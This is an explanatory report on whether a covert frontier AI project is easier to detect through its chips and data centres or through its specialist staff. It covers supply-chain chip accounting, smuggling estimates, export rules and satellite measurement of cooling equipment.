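# Whether a covert frontier AI project is easier to detect by its hardware or by its skilled staff

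## The claim and how it can be tested

A covert frontier AI project is an attempt by a state or company to build AI near the best existing level while hiding the project's existence, scale or purpose from other states or regulators. The concealment can be partial. For example, a government might admit to owning a data centre but lie about what it computes there.

There are two main reasons for interest in detecting covert frontier AI projects. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and a buyer who gets around the restrictions has reason to hide what the chips are for. Several research groups have also drafted treaties that would limit or halt frontier development, and such a treaty would achieve little if a party could cheat undetected. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers several ways a party might cheat, including a state project that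 inspectors may not know about, with strong security and perhaps secret data centres. Many writers on AI governance expect hardware to reveal such a project sooner than staff would. The argument for that view is weaker on staff than on hardware.

### What a frontier project needs

The most important physical input is the AI chip, a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train a model (fit it to data) and then run it. The processing power these chips supply is usually called compute. *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports that Nvidia's H100 chip sold for about $34,000 on its release in 2022 and that a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips.

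The chips need buildings and electricity. One chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 100 megawatts, and cooling and the rest of the data centre can roughly double that. The project also needs money and data, including very large collections of text, images and other material from which the model learns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Leading companies spend far more than that. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts compute and infrastructure spending by one developer, Anthropic, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

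Finally, there are the specialists who design the training methods, prepare the data and keep the machines working. Few people have the skills to advance the frontier. Scher thinks tens of thousands worldwide is a reasonable estimate, but the figure ranges from thousands, if it includes only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, if it includes every software engineer.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A legal agreement would need a more precise definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature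 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty, sets the unit at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 units.

The unit measures theoretical arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and communication between chips. Leaving these out can make a large difference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its compute, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold.

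### The case for watching hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument that compute is a better point of intervention for governments than data or algorithms because it has four properties.

Compute is detectable because large-scale AI work takes a lot of physical equipment. An AI supercomputer holds tens of thousands of chips, draws as much power as tens of thousands of American households, and sits in a building that can cover several football fields and needs permits and a grid connection. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because anyone with access can count chips and look up their specifications. Its supply chain is also concentrated. One Taiwanese company,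 TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced factories need.

The properties are more persuasive in combination. A frontier project needs large numbers of chips, nearly all of which are made at a few known factories, where they could be counted, and end up in a large building with a large power supply. To stay hidden, the project has to evade both the count at the factory and observation of the site. Some advocates rely mainly on the factory count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through the supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers", partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

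Sastry and colleagues expect most data centres to be easy to identify from above. They allow that an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial plant, but note that nobody has yet demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. They add that finding a data centre does not identify the models inside it. Later authors tend to repeat the properties without these qualifications. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives "detectable, excludable, quantifiable" as the accepted rationale for the approach, then questions whether the engineering exists to support it.

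### What the claim says about people

In discussing quantifiability, Sastry and colleagues contrast compute strongly with talent, which they say is difficult to quantify and compare. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary by field. They also note that privacy and freedom of association rightly limit what governments may do to govern people. These points do not address whether an outsider could discover a hidden team.

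For the contrast between compute and talent, Sastry and colleagues cite Belfield and Hua's *Compute and Antitrust* (2022), an essay on competition law published on the legal site Verfassungsblog. Belfield and Hua call compute "more legible and quantifiable" than other sources of market power and say that breaches may be easier to detect in compute. They observe that if a regulator orders a company to hand over staff, the staff may resign. But the regulator they have in mind is measuring the market power of a company that operates in the open. They also class data with talent as hard to measure, whereas Sastry and colleagues treat data as one of the more transparent inputs.

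Being easier to measure than staff does not make hardware easier to find. The capacity of a crate of H100s is known precisely even when the crate is in a warehouse that no inspector has heard of. There is no agreed measure of what a team of 300 researchers can do, but their former colleagues, families and bank accounts could reveal the project. The claim that staff are harder to detect than hardware therefore needs its own evidence.

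Expert opinion does not settle whether hardware or staff is easier to detect. Scher writes that data centres and chips are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint, which supports the case for hardware. Yet whistleblowers come first in his list of ways to expose covert projects, which he ranks informally by cost and benefit. Scher and Thiergart also judge whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that insider reports could still work if a developer split its training over many small clusters, which are harder to find. None of these judgements is based on measured detection rates.

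The question is confusing partly because "the staff" can mean two kinds of evidence. Specialists leave records, such as job advertisements, payrolls and publications, which an outsider can search without speaking to anyone. They can also talk, and information obtained from people, whether recruited agents, defectors or interviewees, is called human intelligence. A weakness in one kind of evidence need not apply to the other. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for verifying AI agreements. Six include satellite surveillance and five include protection for whistleblowers, but only two, both with Scher as first author, include monitoring of where researchers work. Most of the proposals therefore rely on people as informants and give little attention to the records they leave.

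### Four questions inside one word

To be detectable, an input must leave a signature, meaning an observable trace such as heat, a shipping record or a job advertisement. Observers must be able to distinguish that signature from innocent ones and attribute it, which means establishing who controls the facility, purchase or team, and for what purpose. The signature must also appear early enough to act on. An input can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others.

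Whether a covert project leaves a detectable signature depends heavily on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Much useful work happens far below that threshold. Scher cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Ideas that succeed in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a project must still scale up to reach the frontier, which makes its hardware more visible. Smaller sites also employ fewer people, so their staff leave less of a trace. That trace may shrink further if AI systems take over a growing share of AI research, as Scher expects, because software is much easier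 to copy and conceal than a researcher.

Distinguishing a covert project's signature from those of innocent activities is harder than detecting it. A long training run draws high, steady power, but as Ansari points out, so do climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling. Software classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power, network and chip-usage data, but only where the cloud provider cooperated and nobody was trying to evade detection. Ansari found no published study that reports a false-alarm rate for power readings alone. Staff records are also ambiguous, because a researcher who stops publishing may have joined a secret laboratory or an ordinary company that does not publish.

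Analysts can find and study a data centre without learning who uses it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a warning from Epoch AI that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may still leave analysts "in the dark about who uses it". An insider can help more with this than a thermal image can, since employees usually know who pays them and often know what the work is for. Analysts can also know who owns chips without knowing where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but had identified the buildings for only 15% of them. Epoch AI has since widened its map, which covers an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*.

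The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, so an observer who spots the groundworks has at most that long before the machines start. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary on proposals that rival states should sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, doubts that this warning would be long enough. Its main example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which surprised senior American officials and which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. The example is only partly relevant, because DeepSeek was a known company and the officials missed how good its work had become. It does show that observers can count chips correctly and still misjudge progress.

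### Why rare things are hard to find

How far an observer should trust a signature depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among everything that could be mistaken for it. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a covert site triggers the test, divided by the probability that an innocent site does.

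Suppose that a region has 1,000 large sites and exactly one is covert. A test, which might combine heat and power readings, detects 90% of covert sites and wrongly flags 1% of the others. (The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones.) Before the test, the odds that a given site is covert are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.01, or 90, so a flag raises the odds to 90 to 999, a probability of about 8%. The probability is this low because the test would wrongly flag about ten of the other 999 sites.

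Small changes to the example show which numbers matter.

| Version of the example | Probability that a flagged site is covert |
|---|---|
| As above | 8% |
| The test catches every covert site | 9% |
| Wrong flags fall from 1% to 0.1% | 47% |
| 10,000 candidate sites instead of 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 140 candidate sites instead of 1,000 | 39% |

A perfect catch rate barely raises the probability, while a tenfold cut in false alarms raises it substantially. The number of candidates matters just as much. The figure of 140 is an estimate cited by Sastry and colleagues for the number of data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023. A very large covert site would have had few similar sites to hide among that year, though the industry has grown a lot since. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and that there are more candidates at those sizes. Both changes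 lower the probability.

An 8% result is useful as a tip-off, the first evidence that something is hidden, because it cuts 1,000 sites to about eleven. It is poor confirmation, the later evidence that settles what the thing is. The difference matters most when the response is drastic. AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical case in which American officials see China stockpiling chips and prepare sabotage, when China is only building a national cloud service. Inspectors can apologise after visiting ten innocent sites, but a government cannot undo the damage from bombing them.

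The same arithmetic applies to people. A project may have one main site but hundreds of staff. If 200 people in a pool of 20,000 specialists work on it, the base rate is 1 in 100, ten times that of the covert site, and about 48% of the people flagged by a test of the same quality would be on the project. It is unclear whether any search of staff records comes near that quality, and the base rate would be far lower if the pool had to include every software engineer.

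If the flagged site also fails a second test of the same quality, and the two tests err for unrelated reasons, the odds that it is covert rise ninety-fold again, which brings the probability to about 89%. The requirement that the errors be unrelated is hard to meet. A cryptocurrency mine runs hot and draws heavy power, so it would trigger both a thermal camera and an electricity meter, and the second reading would add little to the first. An engineer's account of the building's purpose can also be wrong, but is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

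## Tracking chips from factory to buyer

The case for counting chips at the factory depends on how few companies can make them. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, builds up an AI chip's circuits by repeatedly projecting patterns onto a silicon wafer with a lithography machine. A packaging plant then mounts each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold data close enough to keep the processor supplied. The chip vendor, usually Nvidia, sells the finished part to a company that builds servers. Users buy the servers directly or through distributors, or rent computing time on them from cloud companies.

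| Step | How many firms | Record the firm holds |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | One, ASML | The factory that bought each machine |
| Fabrication of the processor | TSMC makes nearly all | Wafers made for each design company |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory sold to each customer |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with no rival of similar scale | Finished chips of each design |
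| Chip vendor | A handful, led by Nvidia | Chips sold to each direct customer |
| Server maker | More, including Supermicro, Dell and Asus | Serial numbers and delivery addresses |
| Distributor or cloud company | Many | Resale and rental contracts |

Koopmanschap and Barten, who describe the concentration of the first four steps, argue that inspectors could follow every new chip from fabrication to installation and, as a last resort, halt production. They also think nobody could build a covert factory for frontier chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex. But they assume a treaty that requires the factories to disclose their records. Without one, the companies hold the records and outsiders have to estimate what they contain.

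Records from one step of the supply chain can be partly checked against records from another. Each chip design needs a fixed amount of memory, so the memory makers' sales give a second count of chips. If a foundry under-reported its output, some of that memory would be unaccounted for.

A chipmaker can know how many chips it made without knowing who ends up with them. In October 2024, researchers found that a main component of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor came from TSMC, although the United States had barred Huawei from such supplies since 2020. According to an April 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, TSMC had made nearly three million of these components for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered them as its own and passed them to Huawei. TSMC knew how many it had made, but researchers discovered the diversion from the finished processor,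 not from TSMC's order records.

In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, tightened the checks that foundries and packaging companies must make. The House committee complained that unapproved Chinese designers could still order some less complex chips. BIS narrowed that exception with another rule in November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), designers based in China or certain other countries, or with owners there, now generally need approval before a foundry can treat their advanced chips as uncontrolled.

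China is also building a chip supply chain whose records foreigners cannot see. The House committee cites a US estimate that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* put Huawei's expected 2026 capacity at 750,000. The supply chain still depends on foreign suppliers, since the committee found that China had virtually no domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory. Imported memory leaves a foreign sales record, but stockpiling makes it hard to tell when the chips that use it were built.

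### Accounting by subtraction

An observer who knows how many chips exist can limit how many might be hidden without finding any of them:

chips that could be hidden ≤ chips produced − chips traced to known owners

Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier chips and traces 15.7 million of them to an owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million (22%), about 1.12 million are in a general category for China. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies that analysts can name and buyers they cannot. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

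This bound is too loose to rule out a covert project, because the remainder could hold about 45 projects of 100,000 chips each. Identifying more of the small owners would shrink the remainder, but measurement error would soon become the limit. An error of 1% in the production total is 202,000 chips, enough for two such projects. An observer would have to know production and ownership to within about half a per cent to rule out even one by subtraction alone.

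Public estimates are far less accurate than that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* infers most of its numbers from vendors' revenue, analysts' estimates and press reports. Vendors record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server maker, and it can take weeks or months more before the chips are in use in a data centre. Many legitimate chips are therefore between owners at any moment.

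Subtraction also rules out the use of the 15.7 million traced chips in a covert project only if their recorded owners still hold them and are not running the project themselves. If a government hides a project inside the declared data centres of a national company, the unexplained remainder does not change. Smuggled chips can also be counted in the wrong place, because Epoch AI leaves them out of its figure for Chinese companies. A chip that a Malaysian firm bought and sent on to China presumably still counts as Malaysian or falls into the remainder.

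More recent figures measure computing power instead of chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the total in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which leaves over 4 million outside the five companies. Some of that belongs to well-known companies, such as the American developer xAI. The trend only partly helps an observer. The share outside the five has fallen, but the amount has almost certainly risen because total compute has grown so quickly.

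### Licences, inspections and customs records

Governments can demand documents that research groups cannot get, such as export licence applications, which list the goods, the buyer and the intended use before anything ships. The United States has controlled sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It widened the controls in October 2023 and extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits.

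In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. The licence conditions can reveal information about both sales and customers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers for use in the United States, which requires counting both. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers for unauthorised remote use. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 under these licences, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

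Licences record the trade that exporters declare. To verify those declarations, officials make end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that the goods are where the exporter said they would be. BIS has few people to make these visits. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. As of May 2024, the agency reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on its own staff.

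Checks are even harder inside China. A congressional letter quoted by the House committee describes visits that need the Chinese authorities' permission, take weeks or months to arrange, and are escorted by security personnel. The letter was about chipmaking machines, but there is no obvious reason why visits to inspect chips would be easier. Weeks of notice matter more for chips, because a server is far easier to move than a lithography machine.

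Customs declarations give the description, value and destination of each consignment, and analysts can add them up. Grunewald and Fist cite a Nikkei Asia analysis that found over $570 million worth of US chips going from China to Russia in 2022, up from $51 million in 2021. An increase that large is a good reason to investigate. But shippers write the declarations and can mislabel their goods. Chinese sellers told reporters that they had labelled shipments of AI chips as tea or toys, which a search of customs data for chips would miss.

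The November 2026 rule should improve the records for the countries through which many diverted chips pass. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the parties file monthly reports. These must list the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product, its computing power, the quantity and the date, which are almost exactly the entries a chip ledger needs. Grunewald and Fist had proposed going further by requiring a notice to BIS each time a controlled chip changes owner abroad. Without such notices, the official record of a chip can end with its first foreign buyer.

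### How much smuggling the records miss

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives two estimates of how many chips reached China in breach of US rules through 2025, one from each end of the trade.

The estimate of chips diverted from legal channels starts with allegations that Epoch AI collected from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for 89% of the H100-equivalents. About 141,000 come from an alleged scheme at the server maker Supermicro, and about 111,000 from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that appeared to have 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Courts had yet to rule on most of the allegations when Epoch AI published, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

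The calculation that follows is, in simplified form:

smuggled compute ≈ alleged compute × share of allegations that are accurate × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI's median estimates are 80% for accuracy and about 25% for detection, and it assesses arrival in China case by case. If 60% of the alleged compute arrived (an illustrative figure), the formula gives 282,000 × 0.8 × 0.6 ÷ 0.25, or about 540,000 H100-equivalents, close to the median of 530,000 from Epoch AI's full simulation. The result would be about 1.35 million with a detection rate of 10%, and about 170,000 with a rate of 80%.

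The estimate therefore depends most on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI based its figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It reasons that detection is easier than interception because catching a repeat smuggler also reveals earlier shipments. Epoch gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. Both intervals are very wide, even though chip smuggling is probably the best-studied trace of covert hardware acquisition.

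The resale estimate multiplies the number of grey-market vendors in China, where selling these chips is legal, by the number of chips each one sells in a year. *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them, and *The New York Times* found a similar number. Epoch AI allows for 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. Following CNAS, it generally assumes that each sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then scales up the result, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such middlemen. The median is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

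Epoch AI combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion, and gets a median of 660,000 with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total compute and 3% of the world's. The combined interval is narrower than either separate one, but Epoch AI notes that averaging the two sets of simulation results itself narrows the interval and raises the median. The agreement between the estimates still lends them some support, since one relies mostly on investigations outside China and the other on sellers inside it, though a few cases appear in both.

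Grunewald and Fist made the main earlier estimate, a median of around 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. This was far above their October 2023 forecast, which gave even odds that a concerted smuggling effort would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their evidence included 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, from which they inferred a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they called the data patchy and probably unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk later extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI compares the three estimates as follows, with 90% intervals in parentheses.

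| Estimate | Chips smuggled | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The similar estimates confirm each other less than they seem to, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took the structure of its resale model from CNAS. Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents are higher mainly because it thinks smugglers moved on to newer chips sooner, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

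Even the lower end of the range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, would equip nearly three covert projects of 100,000 each, although the chips went to many buyers. None of these estimates measures how many chips ended up in one place.

### What the prosecutions caught

The House committee lists several recent cases. In February 2025 police in Singapore raided 22 locations and arrested nine people over servers diverted to China. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals over at least 21 shipments from a California front company. In December 2025 they announced Operation Gatekeeper, which involved at least $160 million in H100s and H200s that the defendants exported or tried to export. One defendant pleaded guilty. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Supermicro and two associates in a case involving $2.5 billion in servers.

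These cases show that investigators can trace hardware, though usually late. The committee calls enforcement largely reactive, since it often begins after the chips have changed hands. In the Supermicro case, the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, all from April and May 2025, though Epoch AI infers from other passages that prosecutors believe at least half the chips in the scheme arrived there. Epoch AI also notes that BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the charges became public. Governments may therefore detect more than public cases suggest, and estimates based on those cases will lag behind what governments know.

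Two cases raise doubts about how far to trust physical checks. Prosecutors say the Supermicro defendants used dummy servers to deceive compliance auditors, so a visitor could have counted the right number of machines but misidentified them. A separate order for 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch AI lists all 2,400 among the diverted chips.

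Much of the useful evidence came from people. In Operation Gatekeeper, warehouse workers took instructions through a group chat, and the reporting on the grey market relied on brokers who agreed to discuss their orders. Smuggling chips takes many participants, and their messages and testimony can show that a sale was false even when its paperwork looks sound.

Most of the prosecutions identify sellers and middlemen but reveal less about who runs the chips. US officials have sometimes gone further. In February 2026, according to the committee, a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek probably kept restricted Blackwell chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The remark suggests that governments can find chips after the sales records end, but it doesn't reveal how.

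### Chips that never cross a border

A customer can also rent computing time from a foreign data centre. Only data passes between them, so customs officers have no chip shipment to record. For years, renting did not require a licence either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that the agency's rules did not cover computing services, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

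Chinese companies have openly rented chips abroad on a large scale. The House committee cites reports that ByteDance, TikTok's developer, was using about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. A B200 performs more than twice as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so these chips equal roughly 80,000 H100s. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes rented chips, and its ownership figures assign them to the cloud company. In September 2026 it began publishing separate estimates of who uses compute (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026), but these cover five leading developers and would not reveal an unknown one.

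Rental does leave a record in the provider's customer files, and the November 2026 rule tries to use it. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in or owned from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,824 (989 × 16), so the limit is about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* gives a similar figure of 750. A frontier project needs far more than that, and the limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres.

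The rule also covers chips that are already installed. A foreign data centre that later begins to provide such access needs a licence, and those already providing it had 90 days from 19 November to obtain one. Suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers have Chinese owners. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" under the rule includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a data centre's refusal to answer counts as a warning sign.

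How well this works will depend on whether foreign providers know who their customers really are and disclose it. WilmerHale also questions whether BIS already has the legal authority to regulate such services, because BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers to do so.

The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to establish where a model's compute came from. Beijing-based Moonshot AI released the model in July 2026, and it rivalled leading American models on some benchmarks. About a week later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking US export rules. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports his claim that the company had bought servers with Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips and used other GB300s in Thailand,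 "likely to train its AI models". Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, but *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with Kratsios.

Other accounts soon followed. The Information reported that Moonshot had combined Blackwell capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because none had enough alone, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. Bloomberg's sources instead described a cluster of around 20,000 Nvidia H200s supplied by Alibaba, a Moonshot investor. Alibaba called the H200 claim "completely groundless" but did not deny providing 20,000 Nvidia processors, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs*. One of Bloomberg's sources confirmed that Moonshot could access Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia. It remained unclear whether Moonshot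 had rented them, which could have been legal at the time, or bought them, which would have been illegal.

These accounts could all be partly true, since Moonshot may have used several sources of compute for training and for serving customers. But they disagree on the type of chip, its location and the legal basis for its use, even though the company published its model and has a known address. Subtracting the chips accounted for from the total would not reliably reveal 20,000 missing ones, because they are only 0.1% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count, far below the error in any public ledger. Officials may have known about the chips before the model's release, but the public accusation came only after it.

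### Location checks and pending laws

A location check would extend the record past the point of sale. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method using trusted "landmark" servers at known places. A landmark sends a signal to a chip, the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the landmark measures the delay. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so over fibre the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, no part of China is within that distance.

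A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one could mean that the chip is far away or that the network is congested. A chip that never replies could be in China, in storage or broken. Still, if 5,000 chips sold to one customer didn't reply, an inspector would know where to go first instead of having to choose among all the sites in a region.

Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software sends data from each server to Nvidia, and on the two newest generations of chip it can also confirm the hardware's identity cryptographically. It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about 0.5% of the 20.2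 million in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no announced penalty for customers that do not comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no timetable, and that a chip's location does not establish who is using it.

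Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Eastland reports that by early December 2026 negotiators had cleared three export bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for exported advanced chips. The version a House committee approved in March would also require manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

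The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The White House added provisions to the bill against remote use through overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Match Act would press allied countries to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, which should slow the growth of a Chinese chip supply that outsiders cannot count. As described, the tracking requirement would apply to chips as they leave the United States, so it would do little to locate the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have probably already moved.

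## Buildings, electricity and heat

A building full of working chips uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat, even if the chips are missing from sales records. Outsiders can look for both, but they have so far practised almost entirely on data centres whose owners were not hiding them. Their success rates may therefore not apply to a covert project.

### Why cooling equipment is the main clue

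A data centre turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat, whereas an aluminium smelter stores part of its electricity in the metal as chemical energy. The circuits in a data centre's chips resist the current flowing through them, which turns the energy into heat almost at once. The chips store almost none of it, and the data that leave the building by optical fibre carry a negligible amount. A site that draws 100 megawatts therefore has to remove very nearly 100 megawatts of heat for as long as it runs, or its chips will overheat.

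Much of the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the main types. Air-cooled chillers are box-shaped refrigeration units with grids of small fans on top. Water-cooled chillers usually sit indoors and pass their heat to outdoor cooling towers, which stand in rectangular clusters and have much larger fans.

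Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group maps AI data centres, lists two other features that help to distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory: rows of backup diesel generators beside the building and a substation nearby. Substations are easy to recognise in the United States, where they stand in the open, but in China a building often covers them. Cooling equipment is the most informative of the three because its size indicates how much power the computers can use.

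### How Epoch AI gets from a photograph to a chip count

Epoch AI finds most candidate sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases rather than satellite images. *The New York Times*, for instance, alerted its analysts to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They looked over satellite images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. A search for one site sometimes turns up others, as when the analysts were looking for part of a Meta project in Ohio and found Amazon and Microsoft data centres in the same business park.

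The analysts then count and measure the cooling units, for which they need images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres per pixel or better. They record the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the area it covers. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these measurements into cooling capacity. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to about 212 megawatts under the industry's standard conversion of 4,396 watts of heat removed for every 3 gallons per minute.

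The next step is to estimate power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole facility's power to its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

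Dividing the IT power by the power needed to run each chip gives the number of chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power of one chip × overhead)

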